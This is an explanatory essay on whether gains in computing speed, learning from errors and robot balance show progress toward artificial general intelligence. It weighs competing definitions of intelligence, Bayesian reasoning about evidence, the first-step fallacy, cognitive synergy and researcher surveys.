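# Do faster computers, learning from errors and robot balance show progress toward general intelligence?

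## What would count as evidence of progress toward general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine that could reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of situations, including unfamiliar ones. Researchers disagree about whether such a machine exists yet, and most news of progress in AI concerns narrower gains, which are improvements in one resource, method or skill. Computers do more calculations per second than they did a few years ago. Programs change their internal settings after a mistake so that the next mistake is smaller. Robots that used to topple over on a flat floor now run. An engineer can measure each of these gains without finding out how broad the machine's abilities are.

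People who agree on the facts about faster computers, programs that learn from errors and robots that balance still disagree about whether any of these shows progress toward general intelligence, partly because they mean different things by the term. They also seldom say how likely the same gains would have been if machines were getting no closer to general intelligence. Without that estimate, it is hard to say what the gains show.

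### Three definitions

The most mathematical definition comes from two AI theorists. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions from psychologists and computer scientists and boiled them down to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that receives signals and chooses actions. The environment is whatever sends the signals, and one of them is a reward, a number that tells the agent how well things are going. Their toy example is a game in which the environment tosses two coins each round and pays the agent for guessing the number of heads. With fair coins the best policy is to guess one every time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess. Most games, puzzles and jobs fit this form with a little effort, and the formula adds up how the agent does in all of them:

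$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The agent is π, and Υ (upsilon) is its intelligence. Each μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2 to the power of minus K halves an environment's weight for every extra bit, so an environment that takes ten bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes twenty bits has a weight of about a millionth. Υ is in effect a weighted average of the agent's performance across all the environments in E. A machine that only plays chess scores lower than a crude program that records which action led to reward after which observation, because the crude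 program collects at least some reward in almost every environment.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, since no program can compute K for every case. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to build a usable test from it and conceded that this is not straightforward. The weights are also disputable. They rest on Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to that rule. This matters for measuring progress because the weights determine how much each gain counts. Someone who wants a machine that can run a hospital, which takes many bits to describe, has no obvious reason to grade it mostly on simple environments such as coin games.

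Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to measuring performance in the first place. A developer can "buy" performance, either by writing human knowledge into the program or by giving it unlimited practice, and neither makes the program better at anything else. Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Leaving out some of the bookkeeping, each task contributes

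$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

and the measure averages this over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much people value each one. Priors are the share of the solution that the system had before training began. Experience is the relevant and new information that it received during training. Generalization difficulty, a number between 0 and 1, takes more explaining. Imagine the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in training, and ask how much of a good solution to the real test someone would still have to write. If the answer is nothing, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score, however well the system performs.

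People consider a strong human chess player intelligent, but they did not think the same of a program when it played better. This is because nobody is born knowing chess, so a person must learn it using abilities that also help with other tasks. A program can play well by searching through possible moves, which is useful for little else.

Not everyone accepts that efficient learning is what matters. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that today's language models, neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text, are already generally intelligent. A reader quotes their reply to the objection that these models need far more data than a child does under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous: a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery plays just as well as one who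 took a single year. That is true of chess, but the word "general" has more to do with unfamiliar games, and if both masters had to learn one, most people would bet on the faster learner.

A more practical approach is to use the human mind as the standard. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls an AI generally intelligent if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an adult with a good education. The definition is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results by finding which scores rise and fall together. It lists ten broad abilities, gives each 10% of the total score, and adapts human tests to measure them. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) scored as follows.

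| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

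The scores date from October 2025 and don't cover later models. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting is one of many possible choices and that the total can be misleading. For example, a system that scored 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage would in practice have amnesia.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a test can be well standardized for humans and still measure some other property in a machine. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, gives the example of vocabulary size, which correlates with intelligence in children. A language model's designers choose its vocabulary, so a vocabulary test of the model reflects their choice. Hendrycks and colleagues guard against one version of the problem by asking testers to reword questions, which catches memorized answers.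 Rewording does not establish that the ten abilities are correlated in a machine as they are in people, and the case for using the human set of abilities to assess machines depends partly on that correlation.

### What each definition makes of speed, learning and balance

The definitions conflict on speed. Legg and Hutter call including limits on computing resources in the definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if such limits are a fact about the world, the definition need not mention them, and if somebody found a way around them, it would be odd to call the resulting machines unintelligent for using so much computing power. If a rat could solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain would not make it more intelligent than the person. In their formula, the agent and the environment take turns, so it doesn't account for how long the agent spends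 on a move. Learning in fewer turns raises the agent's score, because it can't recover reward missed early on. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) accordingly calls a rapid increase in computing resources a "speed explosion" and uses a separate term for a rapid increase in intelligence.

Chollet treats savings in time and computation as optional additions to the measure for particular purposes. Psychologists have often given speed more weight, and a definition quoted in *AI Evaluation* (2014) says general intelligence covers the "quickness and quality of response to all cognitive tasks". The human-profile definition likewise makes speed one of its ten abilities, measured by ten small tests that include reading, copying text, reaction time and moving a mouse pointer. Both OpenAI models scored three points for speed, which came from reading, writing and arithmetic. They lost most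 of the rest because they handled images and sound slowly or not at all. Even under this definition, which gives speed the most weight, none of the thirty-point rise in total score from one model to the next came from speed.

Learning matters to all three, but in different ways. The Legg and Hutter formula rewards it indirectly, because no agent can know in advance which of infinitely many environments it is in. Chollet considers learning necessary but not sufficient. A program could store every example it has seen and answer each new case with the response that worked in the most similar old one. Such a program learns from data, and with enough examples it could master any video game, but it would be no better prepared for a different kind of problem than when it started.

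The human-profile definition includes long-term memory storage, the ability to retain what is learned, and GPT-5 scored zero on it. GPT-5 also scored zero on adaptation, which is worth one point and means working out an unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong". The model gained its other abilities by correcting errors during training, so learning from errors can produce a system that largely lacks that ability once it is finished.

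Of the three, robot balance gets the least credit under these definitions. Legg and Hutter do not specify an agent's sensors or limbs, so keeping a body upright is one family of environments among infinitely many, and a robot that can do only that earns reward only in that family. Chollet sets aside inborn bodily reflexes as too specific to be of interest, unless the aim is to build an artificial human body. Under his efficiency definition, a running robot would get credit only for how little practice it needed before it could cope with ground unlike any it had trained on. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skill and touch, to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors", so a robot that went from falling over to running a marathon would gain no points on their scale.

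### Component, input and sign

A gain can matter to general intelligence without being part of it, so checking it against a definition is not enough. Much of the disagreement about faster computers, learning from errors and robot balance comes from confusing different ways a gain can be relevant.

A gain is a *component* if it is part of general intelligence. On the human-profile definition, storing new information is one of the ten abilities, so a model that retains on Tuesday what a user taught it on Monday has gained a component. A gain is an *input* if it helps to produce general intelligence. A faster chip is an input because it lets a developer train a larger network in the same time. A gain is a *sign* if seeing it gives us more reason to think general intelligence is getting closer. A temperature of 39 degrees is evidence of an infection, although it is neither part of the infection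 nor its cause. Similarly, a good score on puzzles that no developer had seen could be a sign of progress, even if solving them has no practical use.

Arguments go wrong when they confuse one of these with another. A fast calculator is not intelligent, which shows that speed is not a component of intelligence, but sceptics are wrong to conclude from this that faster computers are irrelevant. Enthusiasts make a similar mistake when they infer from every capable AI system running on fast chips that fast chips show capable systems are near. Every capable AI system also runs on electricity, and few people would treat a new power station as evidence of progress in machine intelligence.

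The claims that a gain is a component of general intelligence, an input to it, or a sign of it need different support. Whether the gain is a component depends on how general intelligence is defined. Showing that it is an input requires explaining what it produces and what else is needed before the result is general. Showing that it is a sign requires comparing how likely the gain would be with progress toward general intelligence and how likely it would be without it.

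### How much a sign is worth

Those two probabilities are how likely the observation would be if some hypothesis were true, and how likely it would be if the hypothesis were false. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means the observation says nothing either way, and the further the ratio is from 1, the more a reasonable person should change their mind. The rule for changing it is short:

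$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance, or odds of 3 to 7, that current methods lead to general intelligence. All the numbers here are made up for illustration. Then a program wins at chess. If current methods do lead to general intelligence, the win was very likely, say 0.9. If they do not, it was still likely, say 0.8, because a program can win by searching through moves, without any general ability. Multiplying the odds by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, raises the probability from 30% to about 33%.

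Suppose instead that a system succeeds at many tasks that neither it nor its developers had met before, and that the probability of this is 0.6 if current methods lead to general intelligence and 0.1 if they do not. The ratio is 6, so the same person should now put the probability that they do at 72%. Even if the hypothesis is true, this success was less likely than the earlier result (0.6 against 0.9), but it is stronger evidence because it would be so unlikely if the hypothesis were false.

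The second number can change when people learn how a system works. Roitblat recalls that Douglas Hofstadter and others once argued that winning at chess would require general intelligence. Someone who believed that might have put the chance of a win without it at 0.05, and the same victory would then have raised their estimate from 30% to 89%. Their reasoning would have been sound, but the 0.05 was wrong, and correcting it required knowing how chess programs work.

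Chen and colleagues argue that no single test is decisive but that evidence accumulates, as it does when people judge each other. In principle they are right. Ten observations, each with the same weak ratio as the chess win, would raise a probability of 30% to about 58%, but only if they are independent. If one search technique wins at chess, we would expect it to win at a similar board game, so the second win adds almost no evidence. A long list of similar achievements can therefore be weaker evidence than a short list of very different ones. Even a long list doesn't rule out that the approach will stop short of general intelligence, and overlooking that possibility is known as the first-step fallacy.

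Who or what produced the result also matters. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting under the Daily Nous report, argues that the same answer is weaker evidence of intelligence from a computer than from an unaided person, and that saying so is not bias. A quick look is enough to recognize fruit in a grocery store, but it would not be if many people had spent a lot of time making things that only look like fruit. This affects the ratio because a student has few ways to do well on an unseen exam without understanding the subject, while a model may have trained on thousands of near-copies of the questions.

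Maudlin goes further and holds that output alone could never show intelligence, since a giant table of stored answers could in principle produce the same output. This seems right to many philosophers as a claim about what "intelligence" means, but it has less force as a claim about evidence. Maudlin grants that the table would be bigger than the visible universe, so no actual machine could have got its score that way. A machine could, however, have got its score by memorizing the exam questions.

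Roitblat raises a related objection. A general method would pass the test, but concluding from a pass that the machine has a general method commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. The conclusion doesn't follow deductively, but a pass can still be evidence. A doctor who infers an infection from a fever commits the same fallacy and is often right, because other causes of fever are less common. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the machine would be to pass using a method that works only for that test, and for some tests this is very likely.

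People who agree on the ratio can still end up far apart if they start far apart. After seeing the success on unfamiliar tasks, someone who starts at 5% should move to 24%, and someone who starts at 60% should move to 90%. Both have learned the same thing from the result, but they will probably keep arguing. It helps to know when a dispute is about the starting point, because arguing over the latest result won't settle it.

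Researchers can design tests so that a high score is stronger evidence of general ability. Chollet recommends that such a test use only tasks its developers could not have known in advance, limit how much practice a system gets, and state what knowledge it assumes. The ARC puzzles, which came out of that work, are an attempt to meet these conditions. But once the tasks are public, developers can train on close copies, and Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI companies sometimes do. From then on, a high score is nearly as likely without general ability as with it.

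## Whether narrow and general ability lie on one scale

News reports and company announcements often call a new AI result "a step toward" general intelligence. The phrase assumes that there is a path, that general intelligence lies somewhere along it, and that the new result points the right way. If so, nobody needs to estimate likelihood ratios case by case, because any improvement in any program brings machines a little closer. Set out in full, the argument runs:

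1. Every intelligent system has a place on one scale, from less to more intelligent.
2. Narrow systems are low on this scale, and general intelligence is further up.
3. Improving a narrow system moves it up the scale.
4. Therefore any improvement in a narrow system is progress toward general intelligence.

Few people argue outright that narrow and general ability lie on one scale, but much writing about AI assumes it. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call this assumption the linear model. They find it in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in which machines start far below the human level, reach it, and eventually pass the combined ability of all humanity. They point out that even predictions of exponential growth in machine intelligence depend on the model, since a growth curve needs a single quantity on its vertical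 axis.

### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel attacked this way of thinking in the 1960s, when AI researchers were reporting their first successes, and called it the first-step fallacy. One of his examples was that a computer that plays the first six or seven moves of a chess game well won't necessarily play the rest well. A program could copy its opening moves from a chess manual and still play badly in the middle of the game, where the positions are new.

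The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the point a general criticism of AI research. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) recounts that Dreyfus described the fallacy as believing that researchers are inching along a continuum with AI at the end of it, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

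The monkey example satisfies every premise of the argument. Height is a single scale, the moon is further up it than the treetop, and climbing moves the monkey upward. At the top of a 30-metre tree, the monkey has covered about one thirteen-millionth of the distance. We still wouldn't call this progress toward a moon landing, because no amount of better climbing will get a monkey there. So the argument also needs the premise that the method behind the gain can reach the goal, or at least contribute to a method that can.

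We can learn little about whether that premise holds from position on the scale. In 1800, balloons would have ranked well above rockets by height reached. Balloons had carried people thousands of metres up, while rockets were mostly fireworks and weapons. But a balloon floats only where there is air, and a rocket also works in empty space. A person had to know how each one worked to see which could lead to the moon.

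Roitblat uses a puzzle to show that someone working on a problem may be unable to tell whether a step brings them closer to solving it. A checkerboard has 32 red squares and 32 black ones. A player removes two red squares at opposite corners, then tries to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each of which covers two neighbouring squares. The player can place 30 dominoes and seem to be 97% of the way there. But every domino covers one red square and one black one, and the board now has 30 red squares and 32 black ones, so the last domino will never fit. Roitblat thinks that researchers trying to build general intelligence similarly have no way to score each step, and distrusts published estimates such as one that put AI at 88% of the necessary capabilities.

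These examples persuade us partly because we already know how they end. Nobody has that hindsight about whether current AI methods are more like trees or rockets.

### What the fallacy does and does not establish

The claim that an early success doesn't show that the same approach will reach general intelligence is much weaker than the claim that no progress toward it has occurred, but it is easy to move from the first to the second. Dreyfus came to hold both. In 2012 he compared early success in AI to climbing a hill, which gives the climber no assurance of reaching the sky. He then said there was no reason to think that researchers were making any progress toward AI, or that AI was even possible.

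The weak claim is correct, but early success can still be some evidence. The strong claim doesn't follow from the weak one, because a step can be progress toward general intelligence without proving that we will get there. Someone who holds the strong claim has to identify an obstacle and show that the method can't get past it.

Dreyfus's candidate was common sense, the everyday knowledge that people use without noticing it. This was a real obstacle for some programs. In the early 1980s, companies invested in expert systems, which followed rules that human specialists had written. Mitchell explains that these systems failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists had relied on knowledge they weren't aware of, and so had left it out of the rules. That is a good reason to think that writing rules would not have led to general intelligence, but a much weaker reason to doubt methods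 that don't depend on anyone writing them.

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, had complained about this kind of overreach in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He accused Dreyfus of treating an "inability to imagine how a particular algorithm can be carried out" as a reason to think no algorithm could do the job, and of declaring some programs impossible that a beginner could write. Papert's tone was hostile, but his point is fair. Failing to see how a machine could do something is weak evidence that no machine can, especially for someone who doesn't write programs.

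The history of neural networks shows how the weak claim can be true while the strong one is false. In 1958 the US Navy demonstrated Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a simple network that learned from examples. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself, and be conscious of its existence". The demonstration came nowhere near justifying that expectation, and eleven years later Papert and Marvin Minsky showed that perceptrons could solve only a very limited range of problems. Yet Mitchell describes the perceptron as a rudimentary precursor of today's deep neural networks, the technology behind language models, so it would have been wrong to conclude in the 1970s that it had been no progress at all. Expert systems were far more useful in their time but contributed much less to later systems.

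Mitchell mostly makes the weak version of this criticism. It targets the first of four fallacies that Mitchell blames for overconfident predictions about AI, and the evidence is a list of announcements. A writer hailed IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution. IBM called its question-answering system Watson "a first step into cognitive systems", and another writer called OpenAI's language model GPT-3 a "step toward general intelligence". Mitchell granted that the field kept advancing in narrow areas, and left open whether larger networks and more data would be enough or whether "something more fundamental is missing".

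With hindsight, the items on this list look quite different from each other. Deep Blue's method could not lead to broader ability because nothing in it applied to tasks unlike board games, whereas GPT-3's successors write software, translate and do mathematics. People used the same phrase for both, which did not help distinguish them.

### Systems that get broader

The better defences of a continuum don't depend on counting every improvement as progress. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who wrote in 2005 that "narrow AI will continue to become less narrow". He expected engineers to refine their methods, invent new ones and combine several in a single system, which could then approach a problem in more than one way, as people do.

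This claim is about breadth, so a better chess program would not support it. An engineer can check it fairly easily by asking whether a new system handles more kinds of task than the old one without extra programming for each. By that standard, Kurzweil was right that AI would become less narrow. The broad systems came mostly from a new method, training networks on text about almost every subject, rather than from extending narrow programs, such as a chess program, to other tasks like drafting contracts.

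One critic of Mitchell's paper thought that GPT-3 didn't belong on the list of false first steps, because it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. The critic agreed that people underestimate the gap between tasks that a program can practice almost without limit, such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks for which there is little data. On this view, GPT-3 mattered because it needed so little to start on a new task. If general intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills, as Chollet defines it, then getting better at learning from few examples is an improvement in one component of general intelligence, and we don't need to assume a universal scale to say so.

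Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind go further and defend the scale itself. In *From AGI to ASI*, they describe a "continuum of machine intelligence" that runs from human-level AI through artificial superintelligence, a system more capable than large organizations of people, to an endpoint they call Universal AI. Universal AI is an idealized agent that no real computer could run, and it gets the highest possible score on the formula of Legg and Hutter, who both co-wrote the report. The formula assigns every agent a number, so it can rank agents as different as a chess program, a person and a household robot.

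The premise that there is one scale has a precise mathematical version, but it doesn't show how to move up the scale. Genewein and colleagues discuss four ways of getting from human-level AI to superintelligence: making current systems bigger, finding new paradigms, combining many AI systems into collectives, and having AI improve itself. A new paradigm would be a move up the scale that replaces the old method. Intelligence can therefore vary continuously even though the methods that produce it do not, just as height is continuous but getting from the treetop to the moon requires a different vehicle.

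They are also cautious about present methods, which they think may keep progressing without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, but may equally reach their natural limits by then. So people who accept the continuum can also accept Bar-Hillel's criticism.

### Many dimensions and no single ranking

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the idea that narrow and general ability lie on one scale. Like Legg and Hutter, they define general intelligence by the variety of goals a system can reach and environments it can cope with, and they agree that it comes in degrees. But there are very many goals and environments, and they see no way to sort and weigh them that isn't arbitrary.

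Suppose somebody tries anyway. They list the types of task, give each type a weight, measure how well a system does on each, and combine the results:

$$S = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_n s_n$$

Here each s is the score on one type of task and each w is its weight. Suppose machine A scores 90 in mathematics and 20 in household tasks, while machine B scores 50 in both. If mathematics has weight w and household tasks have weight 1 − w, A's total is 90w + 20(1 − w) and B's is always 50. A has the higher total if w is more than 3/7, or about 0.43, and B has the higher total if it is less. Measuring the machines more carefully won't settle which is more intelligent, because the answer depends on a weight that somebody has to choose. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that if a Model X assigns a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be an equally plausible Model Y that gives a very different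 result.

Legg and Hutter's weights also depend on a choice of programming language. They are based on the length of the shortest program that describes each environment, and switching languages can change that length by up to some fixed number of bits. A difference of 20 bits changes the weight by a factor of about a million. The difference is small relative to the length of a very long program, but simple environments have short programs and carry most of the weight.

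Using humans as the standard for general intelligence also has problems. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that people once treated mastery of chess as a peak of intellect and stopped doing so when machines achieved it. People are also less general than they tend to think. Nearly all human plans fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space, and humans echolocate poorly compared with dolphins. If we conclude that a self-driving car lacks general intelligence because it fails in a chess tournament, we are judging it by an environment that suits us.

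A single scale might still make sense if one underlying capacity produced success across many domains. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that even humans have such a capacity, and cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that people have a collection of more specific abilities. Psychologists who study the correlations between test scores would dispute this, and the question remains unsettled. The case for a single capacity is weaker for machines. Language models score above the human average on IQ tests, but they may lack the other abilities that tend to accompany a high IQ in people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore expect "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman performance in some areas with errors that few humans would make. In their view, neither a silly mistake nor an excellent result on one kind of task is enough to show whether a system has general intelligence.

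We can still sometimes say that one system is more generally capable than another. If one system does at least as well as another on every type of task and better on some, it will never rank lower under any choice of weights. In the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave two OpenAI models, GPT-5 matched or beat GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so it has the higher total unless all the weight goes to the three abilities on which they tied. Someone could still object to the list of ten. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept comparisons like this, saying that chess machines are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure.

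This also preserves a weak version of the original argument. A chess program that improves at chess without getting worse at anything else ranks higher under any weighting that counts chess at all. Every such narrow gain is therefore progress, but only in the sense that the monkey in the tree has made progress.

### Abilities that work only in combination

Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who popularized the term "artificial general intelligence", suggests that the parts of a general intelligence may do very little until most of them are in place. If so, researchers could be making real progress with almost no visible results.

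Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, point out that researchers can name reasonable tests for a finished general intelligence, such as sending a robot through university, but can't agree on a test for being halfway there. Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a survey of the field, likewise called measures of partial progress "controversial and problematic". One proposed measure is the coffee test, in which a robot has to walk into an ordinary American house and work out how to make coffee. Some researchers think only a system well on the way to general intelligence could pass. Others suspect that a clever team could build a machine that makes coffee in unfamiliar kitchens and does nothing else.

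Goertzel and Wigmore attribute this partly to "cognitive synergy", meaning that the components of a mind depend on each other's help. In their deliberately simple example, a human-level system needs ten components. With eight it is badly impaired, and with six or seven it can hardly do anything. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) gives a reason for this dependence. Each kind of memory, such as memory for facts or for skills, has its own way of creating knowledge, but on its own it would have too many combinations to search, so the components have to help each other narrow the search.

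A toy calculation shows how this could hide progress. Suppose a system's overall performance is the product of the quality of its ten components, each between 0 and 1. If every component is at 0.5, overall performance is 0.5 to the tenth power, or about 0.1%, so the machine would seem not to work even though half of the engineering was done. Raising every component to 0.8 gives 11%, and raising them all to 0.95 gives 60%.

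Goertzel and Wigmore then add a stronger assumption, which they call tricky cognitive synergy. They suppose that for any particular task, some simple specialized system does better than a partly finished general one. This is plausible because a component that has to cooperate with many others is harder to build than one that works alone. If the assumption is true, specialized systems will win every intermediate test, and the results will be weak evidence of who is closer to general intelligence. A commenter on the post who had worked in neuropsychological assessment described a similar problem with brain injuries. Planning requires several mental processes to work together, so a test can reliably show that a patient plans badly without showing which process the injury has damaged.

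This argument could protect any project from criticism. Goertzel and Wigmore were building a general system of their own, OpenCog, and they conclude that a lack of impressive intermediate results may not mean that a project is on the wrong path. They insist that they would love to have a good test. But if projects on the right and wrong paths would both look unimpressive until the end, unimpressive results are almost no evidence either way, and outsiders have no way to tell which kind of project they are funding. Another commenter, Richard Loosemore, suggested looking at how a system had learned a skill, not only at whether it had the skill. Goertzel replied that developers could fake this too, by programming in the finished skill and having the system reveal it in stages.

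Some evidence now counts against the stronger assumption. A reader asked in 2011 whether the Hutter Prize, a text compression competition, would be a good measure of progress toward general intelligence, and Goertzel thought not. He expected small improvements to come from tweaking existing compressors, and he thought a dramatic improvement would be very hard and intermediate progress might not be feasible. But compressing text well depends on predicting what comes next, and language models got steadily better at that over the following years. The intermediate systems were useful, and they handled a wider range of tasks as they improved. This shows that at least one path had measurable intermediate stages, though it doesn't refute synergy in general, since the ability to retain what a user teaches them may still depend on parts that these models lack.

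In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) still held the core AGI hypothesis, Goertzel's term for the view that creating broad intelligence is "at bottom qualitatively different" from creating narrow intelligence. Enthusiasts for deep neural networks, by contrast, tended to expect step-by-step improvements to lead to broad intelligence. Goertzel classed language models as "closed-scope" AI, meaning that what people have put on the internet fixes the range of tasks they can do, though that range is so large that it doesn't look narrow to any individual user. On this account, incremental improvement can't bring the models to human-level general intelligence within realistic computing budgets, but they may become one component of a system that reaches it.

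AI systems have since produced new mathematics, such as a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that Genewein and colleagues mention. This makes it hard to argue that the models are limited to what people already knew. Goertzel could answer that proving theorems is a familiar kind of task, with many examples online, even when the theorem is new. The remaining, narrower disagreement is about how much a situation must differ from anything in the training data before success in it counts as general.

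### What researchers believe

The survey that sceptics cite most often comes from a scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), which collected answers from 475 people for a report on the future of the field. About 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, roughly a fifth were students, and 53% were in North America. Of the respondents, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

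This result is much weaker than it sounds. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, and only 31% chose robots and other AI with bodies, while about 55% chose reasoning, so the 76% may describe a self-selected part of the sample. Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had said that scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI. But the question covered all current approaches, not just language models, and "scaling up" leaves out new ideas that companies might add along the way.

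More importantly, the question was whether current approaches are sufficient. A respondent could think that scaling will fall short and also that language models are a large part of what general intelligence needs, which is roughly Goertzel's position. Symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit rules and logical statements, may be part of what respondents thought was missing. About 62% of those who answered the questions on reasoning estimated that such methods would have to make up at least half of the techniques for human-level reasoning. In its chapter on AI with bodies, the panel was fairly optimistic and wrote that researchers may already have "some (or most?)" of the building blocks. The survey therefore supports the claim that today's path may stop short, but not the stronger claim that there has been no progress.

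The survey also reflects opinion from before March 2025. Fortune reported that, at about that time, OpenAI's Sam Altman was writing that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei was saying that the milestone could come as early as 2026. Neither group is neutral, since company leaders have a financial stake in such predictions and academics have a professional stake in the need for new ideas.

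In *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay for The Yale Review, Mitchell concedes much more than in the 2021 paper, including AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and its help with long-standing problems in mathematics and biology. Mitchell now objects that AI's abilities are "jagged". In people, skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things, but Mitchell argues that in AI it does not.

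One of Mitchell's examples is a test by researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. Their size doesn't affect the total, which is 190. All the models they tested did substantially worse on these problems than on the originals, which is good evidence that those models were not solving the problems the way a careful child would. The results are weaker evidence about the systems of late 2026, because they date from 2025 and models have improved a lot since.

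Mitchell also mentions scholars who think language models are better understood as a cultural technology, like writing, libraries or markets, than as individual minds. On that view, placing a model on a scale of intelligence makes as little sense as placing a library on one. This seems less convincing for systems that pursue a goal over many steps without supervision, but it shows that placing a machine on the scale involves a choice to treat it as an individual mind.

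Mitchell also recalls a failed 2016 prediction by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. He said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Ten years later, there is a shortage of radiologists. Networks did improve at the narrow task of classifying medical images. But a radiologist's job also involves knowing how its tasks relate to one another and adapting to the unexpected, and getting better at classifying images did not give the networks those abilities.

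## Whether a faster mind is a more intelligent one

A network that classified medical scans a thousand times faster would clear a hospital's backlog in a morning, but it would be no better at the rest of a radiologist's job. Few people would dispute this. It is harder to say whether enough speed could ever overcome a mind's limits or would only produce the same thoughts sooner. Researchers have mostly approached this question by imagining minds whose speed changes while everything else stays the same.

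### The fast-thinking dog

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He plainly expected the answer to be no.

Vinge still thinks speed matters. Just before the dog example, he describes a prisoner in a house whose captors think a million times more slowly. Given several years of their own time, the prisoner would surely come up with helpful advice that happened to lead to freedom. Vinge calls this kind of fast thinking "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would take more than speeding up a human-equivalent mind, and he uses the dog to show how large the difference might be.

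People who expect machine intelligence to rapidly surpass ours often point out that silicon is much faster than brain cells and that its speed advantage keeps doubling. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Walsh (2016) replied that a faster dog is still unlikely to play chess. He quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker, who said in 2008 that processing power is not "a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years and agreed that faster computers would help people build it, but he argued that speed would not be enough, since human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training.

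Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, answers that most intelligence tests have a time limit, so a faster mind would get a higher IQ. This is true of anyone who runs out of time on questions they could have answered. But a dog that can't understand the questions would score nothing at any speed, so the reply doesn't help with Vinge's case.

Yampolskiy also replies that nobody has run the experiment, and that a dog has a neural network much like ours, so it might learn to play decent chess with thousands of years of training. He answers the objection that dogs lack the brain structures people use for language by citing people who have nearly normal abilities with most of their brain missing. He argues that these cases suggest brain tissue is more flexible than we assume. He compares the dog to the Intel 286, a 1980s processor that was too slow to recognize live speech but could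 have done so if it ran faster.

The comparison assumes that a dog's brain already contains a procedure that would eventually arrive at chess, which is the point in dispute. A speech program does contain a working procedure, and the old processor only lacks the time to run it. Yampolskiy also changes the experiment by giving his dog a thousand years of lessons, whereas Vinge's dog spends that time on ordinary dog life. If Yampolskiy's dog learned chess, the lessons would deserve some of the credit. Still, he is right that our intuition comes from dogs that live for about a dozen years, and it may be a poor guide to one that could remember ten centuries.

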